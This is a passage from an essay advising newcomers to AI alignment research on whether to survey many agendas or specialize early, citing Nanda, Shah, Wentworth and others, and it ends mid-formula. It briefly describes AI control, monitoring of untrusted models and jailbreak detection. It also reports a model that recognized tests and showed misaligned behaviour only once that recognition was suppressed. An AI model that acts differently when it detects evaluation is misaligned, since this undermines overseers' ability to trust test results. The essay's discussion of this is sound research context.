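# Reading broadly or deeply first: advice for newcomers to AI alignment research

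## What breadth and depth mean for a newcomer

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Fuller definitions also include the systems' goals and values. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) points out that scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice most work deals with behaviour. In advice to newcomers, "alignment" usually refers more broadly to most technical work meant to keep advanced AI from doing large unintended harm.

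A newcomer to AI alignment research has to decide what to learn first. The field is divided into research agendas, which are lines of research that each have their own problem, methods and account of why success would help. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual index from Arb Research, is the most detailed recent attempt to list them. According to its *Methodology* page, it covers about 70 agendas and has about 800 links, up from roughly 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Some of that rise comes from a more thorough search, though Arb also estimates that the field is growing by around 20% a year.

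No textbook sets an order for reading all this. Alignment is preparadigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet share a way of framing its problems, so their maps of the field differ. Arb split its 2024 map into "control" and "understanding" at the top level. For 2025 it switched to "black-box" methods, which treat a model as a sealed unit, and "white-box" methods, which look inside it. The same page lists eighteen other reviews and taxonomies. A postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley posted another, *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*, and warned that it was probably biased towards the areas they knew best.

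A newcomer will meet five families of agendas early on. Interpretability researchers look inside trained models. The best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, uses a model's internal workings to explain its behaviour, for example by locating the internal representation of a concept such as deception and then altering it. Casper and Mindermann report that some developers already use these techniques to supplement their alignment tests, but that it is unclear how often the techniques beat simpler methods. Evaluation researchers measure what a model can do and how it tends to act, and must now deal with models that can often tell when someone is testing them. AI control researchers start from the pessimistic assumption that a model is actively trying to subvert its safeguards, and ask whether its operators can still get useful work out of it and prevent sabotage. Scalable oversight researchers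 look for ways to supervise systems more capable than the supervisor, such as having two strong models debate each other. Theorists try to make ideas like agency and optimization philosophically and mathematically clear, in the hope that plans for aligning much stronger systems can use them.

These families differ greatly in size. Arb Research guesses that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people work on adjusting models' outputs through training. The estimate is between 2 and 20 for *Weak-to-strong generalization*, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety entry on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

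### Two ways to search a tree

"Breadth-first" and "depth-first" come from computer science, where they name two ways to search a tree, a structure that branches out from a single root. A breadth-first search visits everything on one level before going down to the next. A depth-first search follows one branch to the bottom, then backs up and takes the next.

A small tree might have three agendas with two papers under each. The interpretability branch could have Marks and Tegmark's 2023 work on what models internally represent as true or false, and a 2025 paper by Sharkey and colleagues on the field's open problems. The scalable oversight branch could have *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025). The control branch could have papers by Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) and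 Korbak and colleagues (2025), both on how people and weaker, more trusted models can monitor a stronger, untrusted model.

| Item | Place in breadth-first order | Place in depth-first order |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment (the root) | 1 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 2 |
| Marks and Tegmark | 5 | 3 |
| Sharkey and colleagues | 6 | 4 |
| Scalable oversight | 3 | 5 |
| Engels and colleagues | 7 | 6 |
| Goel and colleagues | 8 | 7 |
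| AI control | 4 | 8 |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | 9 | 9 |
| Korbak and colleagues | 10 | 10 |

Both orders eventually reach all ten items, so the order matters only if the reader stops early. After four visits, the breadth-first reader has met every agenda but read no papers, while the depth-first reader has finished interpretability and not yet heard of control. A human reader always stops early, because the real tree gains hundreds of papers a year.

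For a person, breadth-first means learning a little about many agendas or papers before studying any one closely. Depth-first means working on one area until one can do research in it, and learning about others later. Each order shares a weakness with the computer search it is named after. A depth-first search can get stuck in a branch that never ends, and a research literature is close to endless because every paper cites others. A breadth-first search has to keep a list of everything it has seen but not yet explored, so a person reading this way has to remember dozens of half-understood agendas.

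Programmers have a compromise between breadth and depth called iterative deepening, in which they search the whole tree to a shallow limit, then repeat the search to progressively deeper ones. *How to Read a Paper* (Keshav, 2016) recommends something similar for a single paper. The first pass takes five to ten minutes and covers the title, abstract, introduction, headings and conclusions. Readers stop there with most papers. The second pass takes an experienced reader up to an hour and gives a grasp of the content without the details. In the third, the reader tries to recreate the work from the same assumptions, which can take a beginner many hours.

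### Three kinds of breadth

Advice to "go broad" can mean at least three things, and some apparent disagreements come from mixing them up.

One kind of breadth is across agendas, which a survey course such as BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* offers. It is valuable because it lets newcomers compare agendas. Someone who has seen both control and interpretability can at least ask which is the better use of their next few years.

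Another kind of breadth is reading across the papers of a single agenda or family of agendas. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists about 200 outputs under interpretability for one year, 44 of them on sparse coding, a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components. Reading them all at an hour each would take five working weeks, so someone who specializes in interpretability still has to choose between skimming the area and studying part of it in depth.

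The last kind of breadth is across technical subjects such as mathematics and economics. John Wentworth's *Study Guide*, a syllabus for would-be alignment theorists, means this kind when it lists "Breadth over depth" among its guiding principles. Wentworth does fairly theoretical work that borrows models and mathematics from many fields to understand real-world agents, and he says the guide is for people who want to do the same. In the comments, he estimates that most of the material took him five or six years, starting in high school. One reader suggested amending the guide to recommend taking one topic, or a very few, to an extreme, because past a certain point the whole subject starts to look different. Another thought nobody could cover the list in a reasonable time and advised newcomers to find an established mentor.

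A newcomer can be broad in one of these ways and narrow in the others. A student following Wentworth's syllabus might study everything from probability to macroeconomic models for one style of research, and know nothing about evaluations. So his slogan is poor evidence that newcomers should survey all 70 agendas. It is equally poor evidence against an interpretability researcher who tells students to specialize, since that researcher may not object to learning extra mathematics when a project needs it. Wentworth observes that researchers give "wildly different recommendations" on how to enter the field, usually in line with the paths they took.

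### Reading and doing

The word "depth" can also confuse newcomers, because much of the advice to go deep is advice to stop reading and run an experiment. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability work at Google DeepMind, has a three-stage plan in which learners move quickly through the basics, then do throwaway research mini-projects lasting one to five days each, and only then start full projects.

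Choosing one area doesn't settle whether to read or run experiments. A person can go deep into interpretability by reading papers for six months without ever examining a model. Another can explore broadly through experiments, spending three weekends on three mini-projects, one each in interpretability, evaluations and control. Reading teaches newcomers what other people found and why they thought it mattered, while running an experiment shows them whether they can get the code to work, notice when a result is wrong, and tolerate the many hours in which nothing is clear. Keshav's third pass is a way of reading, but it involves recreating the paper, which is already close to doing research.

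The advice to start experiments next week fits interpretability and evaluations much better than theory. In theory research, "doing" means posing small problems and trying to solve them on paper, and some of those problems need mathematics that a newcomer may not have.

### Three plans for 200 hours

This example follows a hypothetical software engineer who writes Python, knows basic machine learning and has 200 hours available, which is five full-time weeks or about twenty weeks of evenings. The splits of those hours below are illustrative, but the reading speeds and the length of the survey course are real.

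Suppose first that she surveys everything. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* was compiled at about two hours per entry by people who say they are not specialists in almost any of it. At that pace, covering 70 agendas would take 140 of her 200 hours. In the remaining 60, she could give a ten-minute first pass to 360 of the review's 800 links. Alternatively, she could make 60 second passes at an hour each, if she already read as fast as an experienced researcher.

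A newcomer who spent two hours on each of seventy entries in the review would be able to see where a new paper fits in the field, repeat the standard criticisms of most agendas and work out whom to ask for more. She could not run an experiment in any of them, and she would have trouble telling a solid result from a weak one. She could also miss errors in the review itself. A commenter from the group behind one entry reported that its three listed outputs had invented titles and that one listed critique did not exist. Without the commenter's inside knowledge, she would probably have accepted the titles. Her picture of the field would also become dated, since Arb's *Methodology* describes the taxonomy as specific to its year.

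Now suppose she picks mechanistic interpretability on the first day and studies nothing else. She might spend 60 hours on coding exercises, 60 on ten papers read closely at six hours each, and 80 on three or four mini-projects. At the end she can reproduce a simple published result and run small experiments of her own. She also has some evidence of her personal fit, meaning how good she is at this kind of work and how much she enjoys it. But she can't explain why she is working on interpretability rather than control, except by repeating somebody else's reasons. If she later changes direction, she can still use the programming practice but will lose much of the value of the close reading.

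The third plan puts a short survey before a project. A course like BlueDot's takes 30 hours. She might spend ten more comparing two or three areas, then 160 in the one she chooses: 40 on exercises, 30 on five papers and 90 on mini-projects or one small project. She would finish with a rough understanding of the main agendas and a piece of work to show a possible mentor. She would have read half as many papers closely as under the second plan and would know very little about the sixty-odd agendas outside the course.

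That last gap matters because a short survey covers only what its designer chose to include. BlueDot lists training-based alignment, interpretability, evaluations, control and scalable oversight among its topics but doesn't list theory. A newcomer with a gift for mathematics could complete the survey, choose sensibly among its options, and still miss the agenda that suited her best.

I don't expect any of the plans to produce much research taste, the learned judgement of which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. People develop it through many projects, including failed ones, and 200 hours is only enough for a few.

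### What the reading is for

Which plan is best depends on what she wants from her reading, and at least three purposes are in play.

A newcomer choosing an agenda needs to compare theories of change, the chains of steps by which research is supposed to make AI safer. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gives roughly this chain for weak-to-strong generalization. Researchers find methods that supervise stronger models better than today's training on human feedback does, track whether those methods fail as capabilities grow, and so keep the stronger systems aligned. She can read a dozen such chains in an afternoon, but judging them takes longer because she needs an inside view, her own reasoned model of the question, instead of deferring to other people's opinions as beginners ordinarily do. Wide and fairly shallow reading helps with this, as does closer attention to critics of the agendas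 she is still considering. She will learn much less about personal fit from reading, and a mini-project is a better test of that.

To become able to do research, a newcomer instead needs to read a few papers to the third pass, while working on experiments or problems that give her a reason to care about the details. She can leave most of the other 70 agendas for later.

Understanding colleagues is a more modest aim. Keshav recommends the second pass for papers that interest a reader but lie outside their speciality. After it, the reader should be able to summarize the main argument and its evidence to someone else. An interpretability researcher needs about that level of understanding to follow a talk on control. She doesn't have to reach it before she starts work, and choosing what to read will be easier once she knows what her colleagues work on.

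## The case for surveying many agendas first

Advocates of surveying first rely on four arguments, which differ in strength and in how much reading they would justify.

### Choosing what to work on

In August 2022, Neel Nanda wrote that people in the field overrate inside views. He pointed out that people hold contradictory ones with equal conviction, so they can't all be right. He predicted that most people would do better to adopt the beliefs of one of five respected alignment researchers, picked at random, than to rely on their own reasoning. He advised building an inside view of one's own domain. An interpretability researcher needs to know how to make progress in interpretability and how that progress bears on AI risk, but has much less need for a view on when advanced AI will arrive.

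Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in a comment. He agreed that someone who has already chosen interpretability should concentrate on it. But he wrote that choosing an agenda is also an important decision, and that it benefits from a broader view. The choice can commit a newcomer to years of work, agendas probably differ a lot in how much they would help, and nobody can compare them after looking at only one.

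Newcomers who ask an expert what to work on instead of comparing agendas themselves can go wrong, as an example in Shah's comment shows. Bob asks Alice, an expert, what is most valuable to work on, and she says robustness, which means making neural networks behave reliably on unusual or hostile inputs. Alice has a detailed picture of how AI could go wrong and which kinds of robustness would help, but Bob learns only the word. If he starts a project right away, he will probably improve robustness in some way that doesn't help alignment. Shah puts Bob's chance of making valuable progress at perhaps 1%.

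Suppose Bob instead thinks it through himself and favours impact regularization, which means penalizing an AI for large effects on the world. Alice is still more likely to be right about which area matters more, but Bob understands why his own choice would help, and Shah now puts his chance of making progress at perhaps 50%. Robustness would have to be more than fifty times as valuable as impact regularization for Bob to do more good by choosing it.

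Shah made up those percentages to illustrate the point, and the example supports reading broadly less than it seems to. Bob's problem is that he doesn't know why Alice's area matters, which he could fix by studying her reasons closely, without looking at any other agenda. He needs breadth only to think of impact regularization at all. Shah also concedes that if Alice is around to mentor Bob, carrying out her agenda would probably do more good than either of his other options. And Shah calls it "a pretty reasonable strategy" to pick a domain by deference and then build an inside view of that domain alone. So a newcomer who plans to work alone has more reason to survey many agendas than one with an offer from a good mentor, who can skip most of the survey.

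Nanda had also written that inside views form naturally, and form better alongside real work than through months of solitary thought. Shah answered that he had formed his through months of reading, thinking and talking to fellow graduate students. He argued that working on a topic gives a researcher a view of that topic, but that nobody could run experiments on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to find out which agendas would matter. That argument was stronger in 2022 than it is now, because real models misbehave often enough that Anthropic's interpretability team puts significant effort into investigating incidents (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Nanda accepted much of Shah's criticism for future research leads, but thought they could form their views on the job, under a mentor. Both men were describing what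 had worked for them, which is weak evidence about what works for others.

### Learning other people's framings

John Wentworth, the theorist who wrote the *Study Guide*, considers the field preparadigmatic. Researchers therefore have to explain their own framings to people who think differently, and they have to understand other people's framings or they will get little use out of criticism. For this reason, he advises would-be independent researchers to read quite a lot, but most of it lightly, skimming a range of existing approaches and going deeper into those that most resemble the direction they want to take. Skimming is useful even when it fails, because readers learn which framings they don't understand.

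Wentworth then has newcomers answer what he calls the Hamming Questions, after the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them? He thinks newcomers' most common mistake is having no model of the main obstacles to alignment, or of how their work would address them. The exercise requires some breadth, because nobody can rank problems without knowing a fair number of them.

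Another independent researcher objected in the comments that people just starting to dabble won't have good answers. He had begun by writing a talk summarizing the field for beginners, because he found it easier to study a topic when he had a use for the knowledge. This is a good way to survey the field, since the reading ends when the talk is ready.

Wentworth's *Study Guide* makes the case for breadth across technical subjects, which is separate from surveying many agendas. He has drawn on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory, and he argues that people with unusual combinations of tools are more likely to find a new approach or notice a problem everyone else has overlooked. He agreed with a commenter who pointed out that PhD programmes usually train people narrowly after the first year or so.

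Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has spent about a decade on what he considers the hard part of the problem, gives nearly the opposite advice. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, posted under the name tsvibt, he recommends some of the less mathematical work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on alignment, and suggests "not reading very much more". He thinks the field has not solved its problems, stated them well, or worked out which ones matter. No list of the right problems exists, so nobody can find them by reading. In the comments he compares the task to reaching the moon starting from ancient Greek technology, and most current alignment research to making nicer naked-eye sketches of the moon.

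Benson-Tilsen wants newcomers to replace reading with a game in which they invent a proposal for a safe AGI and then work out why it must fail. He suggests doing this perhaps five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. He recommends starting with complete proposals, because people who examine only components don't learn to spot when a proposal has just moved the difficulty somewhere else.

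If he is right, a survey of the field would mostly teach a newcomer the wrong questions. He has seen people go for years without doubting the assumptions behind their research, so a survey might also make those questions harder to drop. He says that he offers no evidence for his advice and doesn't know how well his mentoring has worked. He also limits the advice to people attempting the core problem. Someone who wants to work on evaluations can find plenty of usable problems in the literature.

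Benson-Tilsen and Wentworth would both have a beginner sample other people's approaches, but Benson-Tilsen would have the beginner spend much more of the time attacking them. He complains that researchers fail to build on what others have learned, and he tells newcomers to study those lessons while deferring as little as possible. He also wants them to break proposals from the literature, which requires reading some. Even for theorists, then, "read very little" overstates his disagreement with Wentworth.

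### When a specialism loses its standing

Research areas sometimes disappoint, as sparse autoencoders did in interpretability. A specialist who knows only one area may be slow to notice and may not know where to go next, so it seems prudent to learn about several before betting on one.

A language model's intermediate results are long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers think that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, but the directions aren't labeled. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second neural network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, commonly one with about 100,000 entries. Researchers hoped that each entry would match one recognizable concept, so that they could see which concepts a model was using, including ones they hadn't thought to look for.

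Two teams published promising results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2023. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Nanda said that even a tiny one-layer model had yielded three separate features for Base64, a text encoding for data, and that he wouldn't have expected any of that. SAEs became "a bit of a craze" for most of 2024, and his own team built a set of them for other researchers, using about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3. Newcomers were heavily involved. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga attributes much of the technique's popularity to Nanda's charisma and the number of excitable young people he was mentoring.

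SAEs disappointed researchers when applied to practical tasks. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Nanda's team, reported an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks, which are worded to get a model past its safety training. They tested their detectors on jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. They expected a detector built from a few SAE entries to do better on these than a linear probe, a very simple classifier trained directly on labelled activations. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using one SAE entry couldn't fit the training data. One using about twenty entries could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

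Part of the problem is that training rewards an SAE for using few entries at a time, which isn't the same as finding natural concepts. Nanda gave 80,000 Hours the example of a model that represents both "starts with E" and "elephant". The word "elephant" always starts with E, so the SAE can use one entry for it instead of two by including the first idea in the second. The other entry then means something like "starts with E but isn't elephant", which isn't a natural concept.

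Smith and colleagues did find SAEs useful for spotting accidental patterns in their data, such as formatting that differed between harmful and harmless prompts. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) got similar results with simpler methods here too. Nanda co-authored both. His team stopped prioritizing basic SAE research, and by September 2025 he was telling newcomers that the field was at the tail end of a fad. He meant small improvements to SAE design and papers whose only motive was to try SAEs on one more task, including some of his own. He still recommended SAEs for exploring a model when a researcher doesn't know what to look for.

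The evidence on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) since then is mixed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were known, and three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features. On real activations, it compared trained SAEs with versions whose key parts were fixed at random values. The random versions scored about as well, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing a model's behaviour. However, a newer paper argues that SAEs can beat simple methods at steering models, in response to an earlier paper that found the reverse.

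Some researchers question whether the field needed learned dictionaries. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's individual neurons are concise and predictable units, though much of the field had given up on them as too tangled. Co-author Nick Cammarata made a related case in a 26,000-word blog post that drew excitement and doubt. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the post little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

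Interpretability as a whole is still well regarded, though its aims have changed. Lindsey wrote on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to decompose models completely to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He thinks the need for interpretability is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

That history supports the usual reply to worries about specializing, which is that many skills carry over. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability researchers have skills, tools and tastes that suit other safety problems. It describes a case in which Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%, but the model had become good at recognizing tests. When interpretability researchers weakened its internal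 representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Interpretability methods had made the evaluation useful again, though SAEs had not outperformed the simpler steering technique. A newcomer who spent 2024 on SAEs would still have learned to run experiments on a model's internals.

It's also doubtful that an initial survey would have helped. A newcomer who surveyed the field in early 2024 would have found SAEs near the height of their popularity, and might well have chosen them for that reason. Comparing SAEs with simple alternatives and occasionally checking findings in neighbouring areas would have protected the newcomer better. The episode is a better argument for staying informed after specializing than for a long survey beforehand.

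### Exploring before focusing in other careers

Evidence from other professions suggests that people do well to explore and then focus. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) studied periods in which someone produces several high-impact works close together. It covered the careers of 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists, and measured impact by auction prices, IMDB ratings and citations within ten years, respectively.

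They used algorithms to sort each person's works into styles or topics, then calculated how widely the person had spread their effort:

H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n

Here pᵢ is the share of works on topic i, and n is the number of works in the period. A scientist who writes six papers scores 0 if all are on one topic, about 0.61 if they are split evenly among three topics, and 1 if each is on a different topic. The chemist John Fenn scored 0.55 before his hot streak and 0.25 during it, when he concentrated on the work that later won him a Nobel Prize.

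Liu and colleagues compared these careers with versions in which the hot streak started at a random point. Hot streaks were more likely to begin when someone moved from exploring to focusing than in this random baseline, by 20.5% for artists, 13.8% for directors and 19.2% for scientists. They were less likely than in the baseline to begin when someone focused without exploring first, or explored without focusing afterwards. Scientists also tended not to settle on the most popular or most recent of the topics they had explored.

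This is weak evidence for a newcomer to alignment. The researchers describe the effect as modest and the evidence as correlational. A scientist may narrow their focus because they have already found a promising idea, in which case the idea explains both the focus and the success. The sample includes only people with careers long enough to analyse, so it leaves out anyone who explored for years, produced little and left. "Exploring" here also meant producing finished work on varied topics, which a beginner starts to do by completing small projects in three areas, not by reading summaries of forty agendas.

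The finding is still hard to dismiss, since the pattern appears in three very different professions and holds after controlling for career stage and personal habits. It mildly supports trying several kinds of research before settling on one, but not surveying indefinitely.

### What a survey costs

The plainest cost is time. A survey of all 70 agendas would take up most of the software engineer's 200 hours.

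A survey can also make it harder to start. One recent graduate who wanted to enter the field described following links from article to article, each of which convinced him to do something different. He concluded that he had learned less than he would have by trying something, and Nanda warns newcomers about the same pattern. Some people also come to feel they aren't allowed to do safety work until they have a complete view of the problem. Nanda guessed in 2022 that perhaps 40% of those who try to form inside views run into difficulties such as this or severe stress.

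AI assistants have made reading much faster. In September 2025, Nanda advised newcomers to give an assistant the full text of a paper, ask for a summary and then ask it questions. He also suggested that they explain a technique back to the assistant and ask for criticism, presenting the explanation as someone else's to avoid flattery. He thought models at the time struggled to beat experts but often beat novices, and he expected his advice to become outdated quickly. Today's models are considerably stronger. If we assume that an assistant cuts the time per agenda from two hours to thirty minutes, the engineer could cover all 70 in 35 hours, only a little longer than a survey course takes.

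A newcomer who surveys agendas with an AI assistant would learn less about each one. Nanda has estimated that readers who write their own summaries get about ten times the value for twice the time, and an assistant makes that step easy to skip. She would also still have to judge what she read. In early 2024, she could have learned what researchers hoped for from a perfectly accurate summary of the leading SAE papers, but not how SAEs would compare with linear probes at detecting harmful prompts, because Nanda's team had not yet run the experiment.

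## The case for starting deep, and what Neel Nanda advises

Neel Nanda warns against months of reading, but he also recommends breadth at several points, and he tried several kinds of research before he settled on one. People often cite him for the depth-first view and shorten his advice to "stop reading and do research", which leaves out the breadth.

### Nanda's guide to interpretability

Nanda last updated his guide to mechanistic interpretability in September 2025. The first of its three stages covers the basics, and he allows at most a month of full-time work for it, or about 200 hours. Newcomers build a small transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) from scratch, become fluent in linear algebra, and learn a handful of techniques well enough to code them.

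One of those techniques is activation patching, which Nanda explained in his July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. A researcher asks a model which sport Babe Ruth played, but replaces part of its internal activity with activity recorded when it was asked the same question about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes to basketball, that part of the model holds the relevant knowledge.

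Nanda tells newcomers to favor "breadth over depth" in their first month, meaning breadth across the techniques and papers of interpretability. He tells them to move on after that month, whether or not they feel ready.

Nanda recommends a "barbell" strategy for papers, in which newcomers put minimal effort into most and a lot into a few. They should read at least one in full, summarize it, and be able to explain why its authors wrote it. With 20 hours, for example, someone could skim 60 papers for five minutes each and spend the other 15 hours on two. Spending an hour on each paper instead would leave them with 20 half-understood papers.

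Nanda then recommends two to four weeks of mini-projects, typically reproducing a published result and extending it slightly. He tells newcomers not to worry about whether the idea is good or new, and to spend at least an hour afterwards working out what went wrong.

After that they work in sprints of one to two weeks. At the end of each sprint they switch to something else unless the project is going very well, in which case they continue it as a longer project. Nanda again tells them to "lean into breadth over depth", because beginners often get stuck in an ambitious first project they can't bear to give up.

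A newcomer who follows this timetable starts her first sprint after six to eight weeks. By then she has gone deep in the sense of committing to one field, but she has sampled widely within it.

### How long to compare agendas first

The guide is for people who have already chosen interpretability. In the comments, the recent graduate who kept following links from article to article asked whether someone who already understands the alignment problem should spend hours, days or weeks comparing agendas before choosing one.

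Nanda didn't choose between breadth and depth. He called himself "a big fan of exploring", but thought one of the best ways to explore is to start learning an area's basics. Many applicants to his mentoring stream are new to interpretability and spend a weekend on a small project. He expected them to learn much more about whether they want to do interpretability from this than from reading papers. He added that trying things is less helpful for people who mainly want to think about theories of change, and that it's "pretty valuable" to know the key recent papers in each subfield.

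Nanda thinks newcomers learn whether a research area suits them by doing a project in it, and that reading helps them judge its impact, so he doesn't tell them to skip comparing areas.

Nanda suggested allowing more time in 2022. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, he proposed spending perhaps 10% of one's time on strategy and high-level thinking in the long term, and more early on, when facing decisions such as which career path to take. In a 2,000-hour working year, 10% is 200 hours, more than six times the length of BlueDot's survey course.

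### How Nanda chose

Nanda became interested in AI safety in his final year as an undergraduate, when his default plan was a job in finance. He felt he had to work out which agendas were useful before he took a permanent position, and the pressure nearly made him give up. Instead he took a year out and did three internships. He worked on mathematical theory at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, fairness and bias in machine learning at DeepMind, and interpretability at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He asked every researcher he met how their work was supposed to matter. Then he joined Anthropic to work on interpretability under Chris Olah, though he wasn't sure it was the best option.

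He also took the first run of a survey course organized by Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher. For his final project, he began an overview of the whole field, which he published in 2021 after about 70 hours of work and feedback from more than 30 people. He wrote that understanding the different approaches was the best way he had found to understand the field. The published version is about 4,000 words long, condensed from a 25,000-word draft that he later said he would probably never finish.

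A researcher who worked on corrigibility, the property of letting people correct or shut down an AI system, complained that Nanda's overview left it out of a list of the most prominent agendas. Nanda replied that he had included agendas he understood well enough to summarize, and changed the wording.

Nanda's year is a good example of exploring broadly before focusing, and he did much of the exploring through research. It shows that he made his own choice after seeing several alternatives, but it is weak evidence that others should copy him, since few newcomers can get three internships. BlueDot also quotes him calling its course "one of the best low commitment ways to learn about AGI Safety". The quote is an advertising testimonial, and he wasn't comparing the course with a weekend project, but someone who objected to surveys wouldn't have given it.

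In the guide, Nanda also advises newcomers motivated by safety to check whether an area more neglected than interpretability appeals to them, such as control or scalable oversight. He told Wiblin that interpretability is probably too popular relative to other alignment research, partly because of the romance of understanding an alien mind, and partly because of its better tutorials and low computing costs. This is a problem for the advice to just start somewhere, because newcomers who follow it will tend to start where starting is easiest and end up in interpretability without having chosen it. Nanda still thinks interpretability needs people, because safety as a whole has too few and some people suit interpretability much better than anything else.

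His position has since moved further from the slogan. In *Summer 2026*, MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors, describes his approach as first identifying what stands between the present situation and where researchers want to be by the time AGI arrives, then choosing work based on what they find. For the first step, a newcomer needs some idea of what other safety agendas can and can't do, or a mentor who has one, because interpretability tutorials alone aren't enough.

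### What early projects teach

Nanda recommends starting research early mainly because of the feedback it provides. He sorts research skills by how quickly that feedback arrives. It takes minutes or hours for writing and debugging an experiment, weeks for deciding which experiment to run next or when to abandon a project, and months for coming up with good ideas. He advises learning the skills with fast feedback first, and reducing the need for the slower ones by extending someone else's paper or taking an idea from a mentor.

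This is a good argument about how to learn research, but it doesn't help much with choosing an agenda. Nobody can tell within weeks whether control was a better choice than interpretability, and finding out may take years.

Early projects are better evidence about fit, and Nanda relies on them when he selects people. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he asks applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. The best 32 or so get five weeks of paid exploration ending in a two-week sprint, and about eight of them go on to write a paper with him. He evidently thinks he can learn a lot about a person from 12 hours of work, but he wants to see two more weeks before committing to them. A newcomer should probably treat her own first weekend as informative but not conclusive, especially if it goes badly. One weekend of interpretability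 also can't tell her whether she would enjoy evaluations more, so she needs at least a second weekend in another area.

Nanda also argues that working on a project makes reading more useful, because newcomers learn which gaps in their knowledge matter. This is plausible for papers close to the project. But someone studying a model's internals will rarely need to read about debate between models, so if she reads only what her project requires, she may never come across a research agenda that would have suited her better.

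Richard Ngo gave similar advice in 2023. He thought people should choose between safety jobs mainly on personal fit, because the gap between a great fit and a mediocre one outweighs most other differences in impact. To find that fit, he advised them to do hands-on work and see how quickly they progress. He recommended that all alignment researchers eventually learn the ideas in his alignment curriculum. But for most people who had decided on alignment research and weren't yet machine learning researchers, he thought practical research skills should come first. He said they could start with first-year undergraduate mathematics, and listed Nanda's guide among the ways to learn.

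For governance research, Ngo advised newcomers to pick one topic and try to become an expert on it. He thought starting with broad strategy was a bad plan. He suggested about two dozen topics, such as tracking advanced chips around the world, and thought someone with no background could advance knowledge of one of them within six months and would branch out naturally from there.

Ngo's advice is in tension with his own view that research is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few directions produce most of the value and many fail. If so, choosing the right direction should matter at least as much as fit. He dealt with this partly by choosing for his readers. He ranked the alignment agendas, said which ones he thought newcomers overrated, and supplied the governance topics. A newcomer can safely start deep on a list like that if it is recent and whoever wrote it has good judgement. Ngo's list is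 now dated, because he described evaluations as an area where researchers had published little.

All this advice comes from experience, without a comparison group. According to Wiblin, Nanda has mentored about 50 junior researchers, seven of whom work at major AI companies. He has therefore had a good view of beginners' mistakes. But he chose them partly for how well they did on a short project, so their success is weak evidence of how they would have done after a longer survey.

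### Ten researchers who disagree

Nanda also gives a more theoretical argument for committing to one agenda in his 2022 post. Suppose there are ten good AI safety researchers who all believe different things, and a newcomer gives each a 10% chance of being right. Nanda argues that she should pick one at random, adopt that person's views completely and work on their agenda. He thinks she will do more good in expectation this way, even if only one of the ten is right, because she will get much more research done. Research involves many small decisions, and a single framework helps her make them well.

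Nanda gives no formula, so this extension is only an illustration. Suppose exactly one of the ten agendas is worth anything, and let f(x) be what the newcomer achieves on it by spending a fraction x of her year there, with f(1) = 1. If she splits the year equally, she spends a tenth of it on the right agenda and achieves f(0.1). If she concentrates on one agenda, she has a 10% chance of picking the right one, so her expected output is 0.1 × f(1).

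| Returns to effort | f(x) | Splitting | Concentrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | x | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Increasing | x² | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Diminishing | √x | 0.32 | 0.1 |

Nanda is therefore right only if doubling the time spent on an agenda more than doubles the output. For beginners it probably does. He allows 200 hours for the basics of interpretability, which is a tenth of a 2,000-hour year, so someone who split a year between ten agendas might learn the basics of each and do research in none. In practice she would do somewhat better, because she would only have to learn Python and machine learning once.

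Returns are more likely to diminish for the field as a whole, since the first people to work on an agenda can take its easiest problems. This is a reason for different people to specialize in different agendas. Newcomers would spread out evenly if they all picked at random, as in Nanda's example, but in practice many pick interpretability.

The same model can put a price on a survey. Suppose returns follow x², and the newcomer has T hours in total. She surveys for s hours and puts the rest into one agenda. To do as well as someone who picked at random on the first day, she needs this chance of choosing the right one:

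p = 0.1 / (1 − s/T)²

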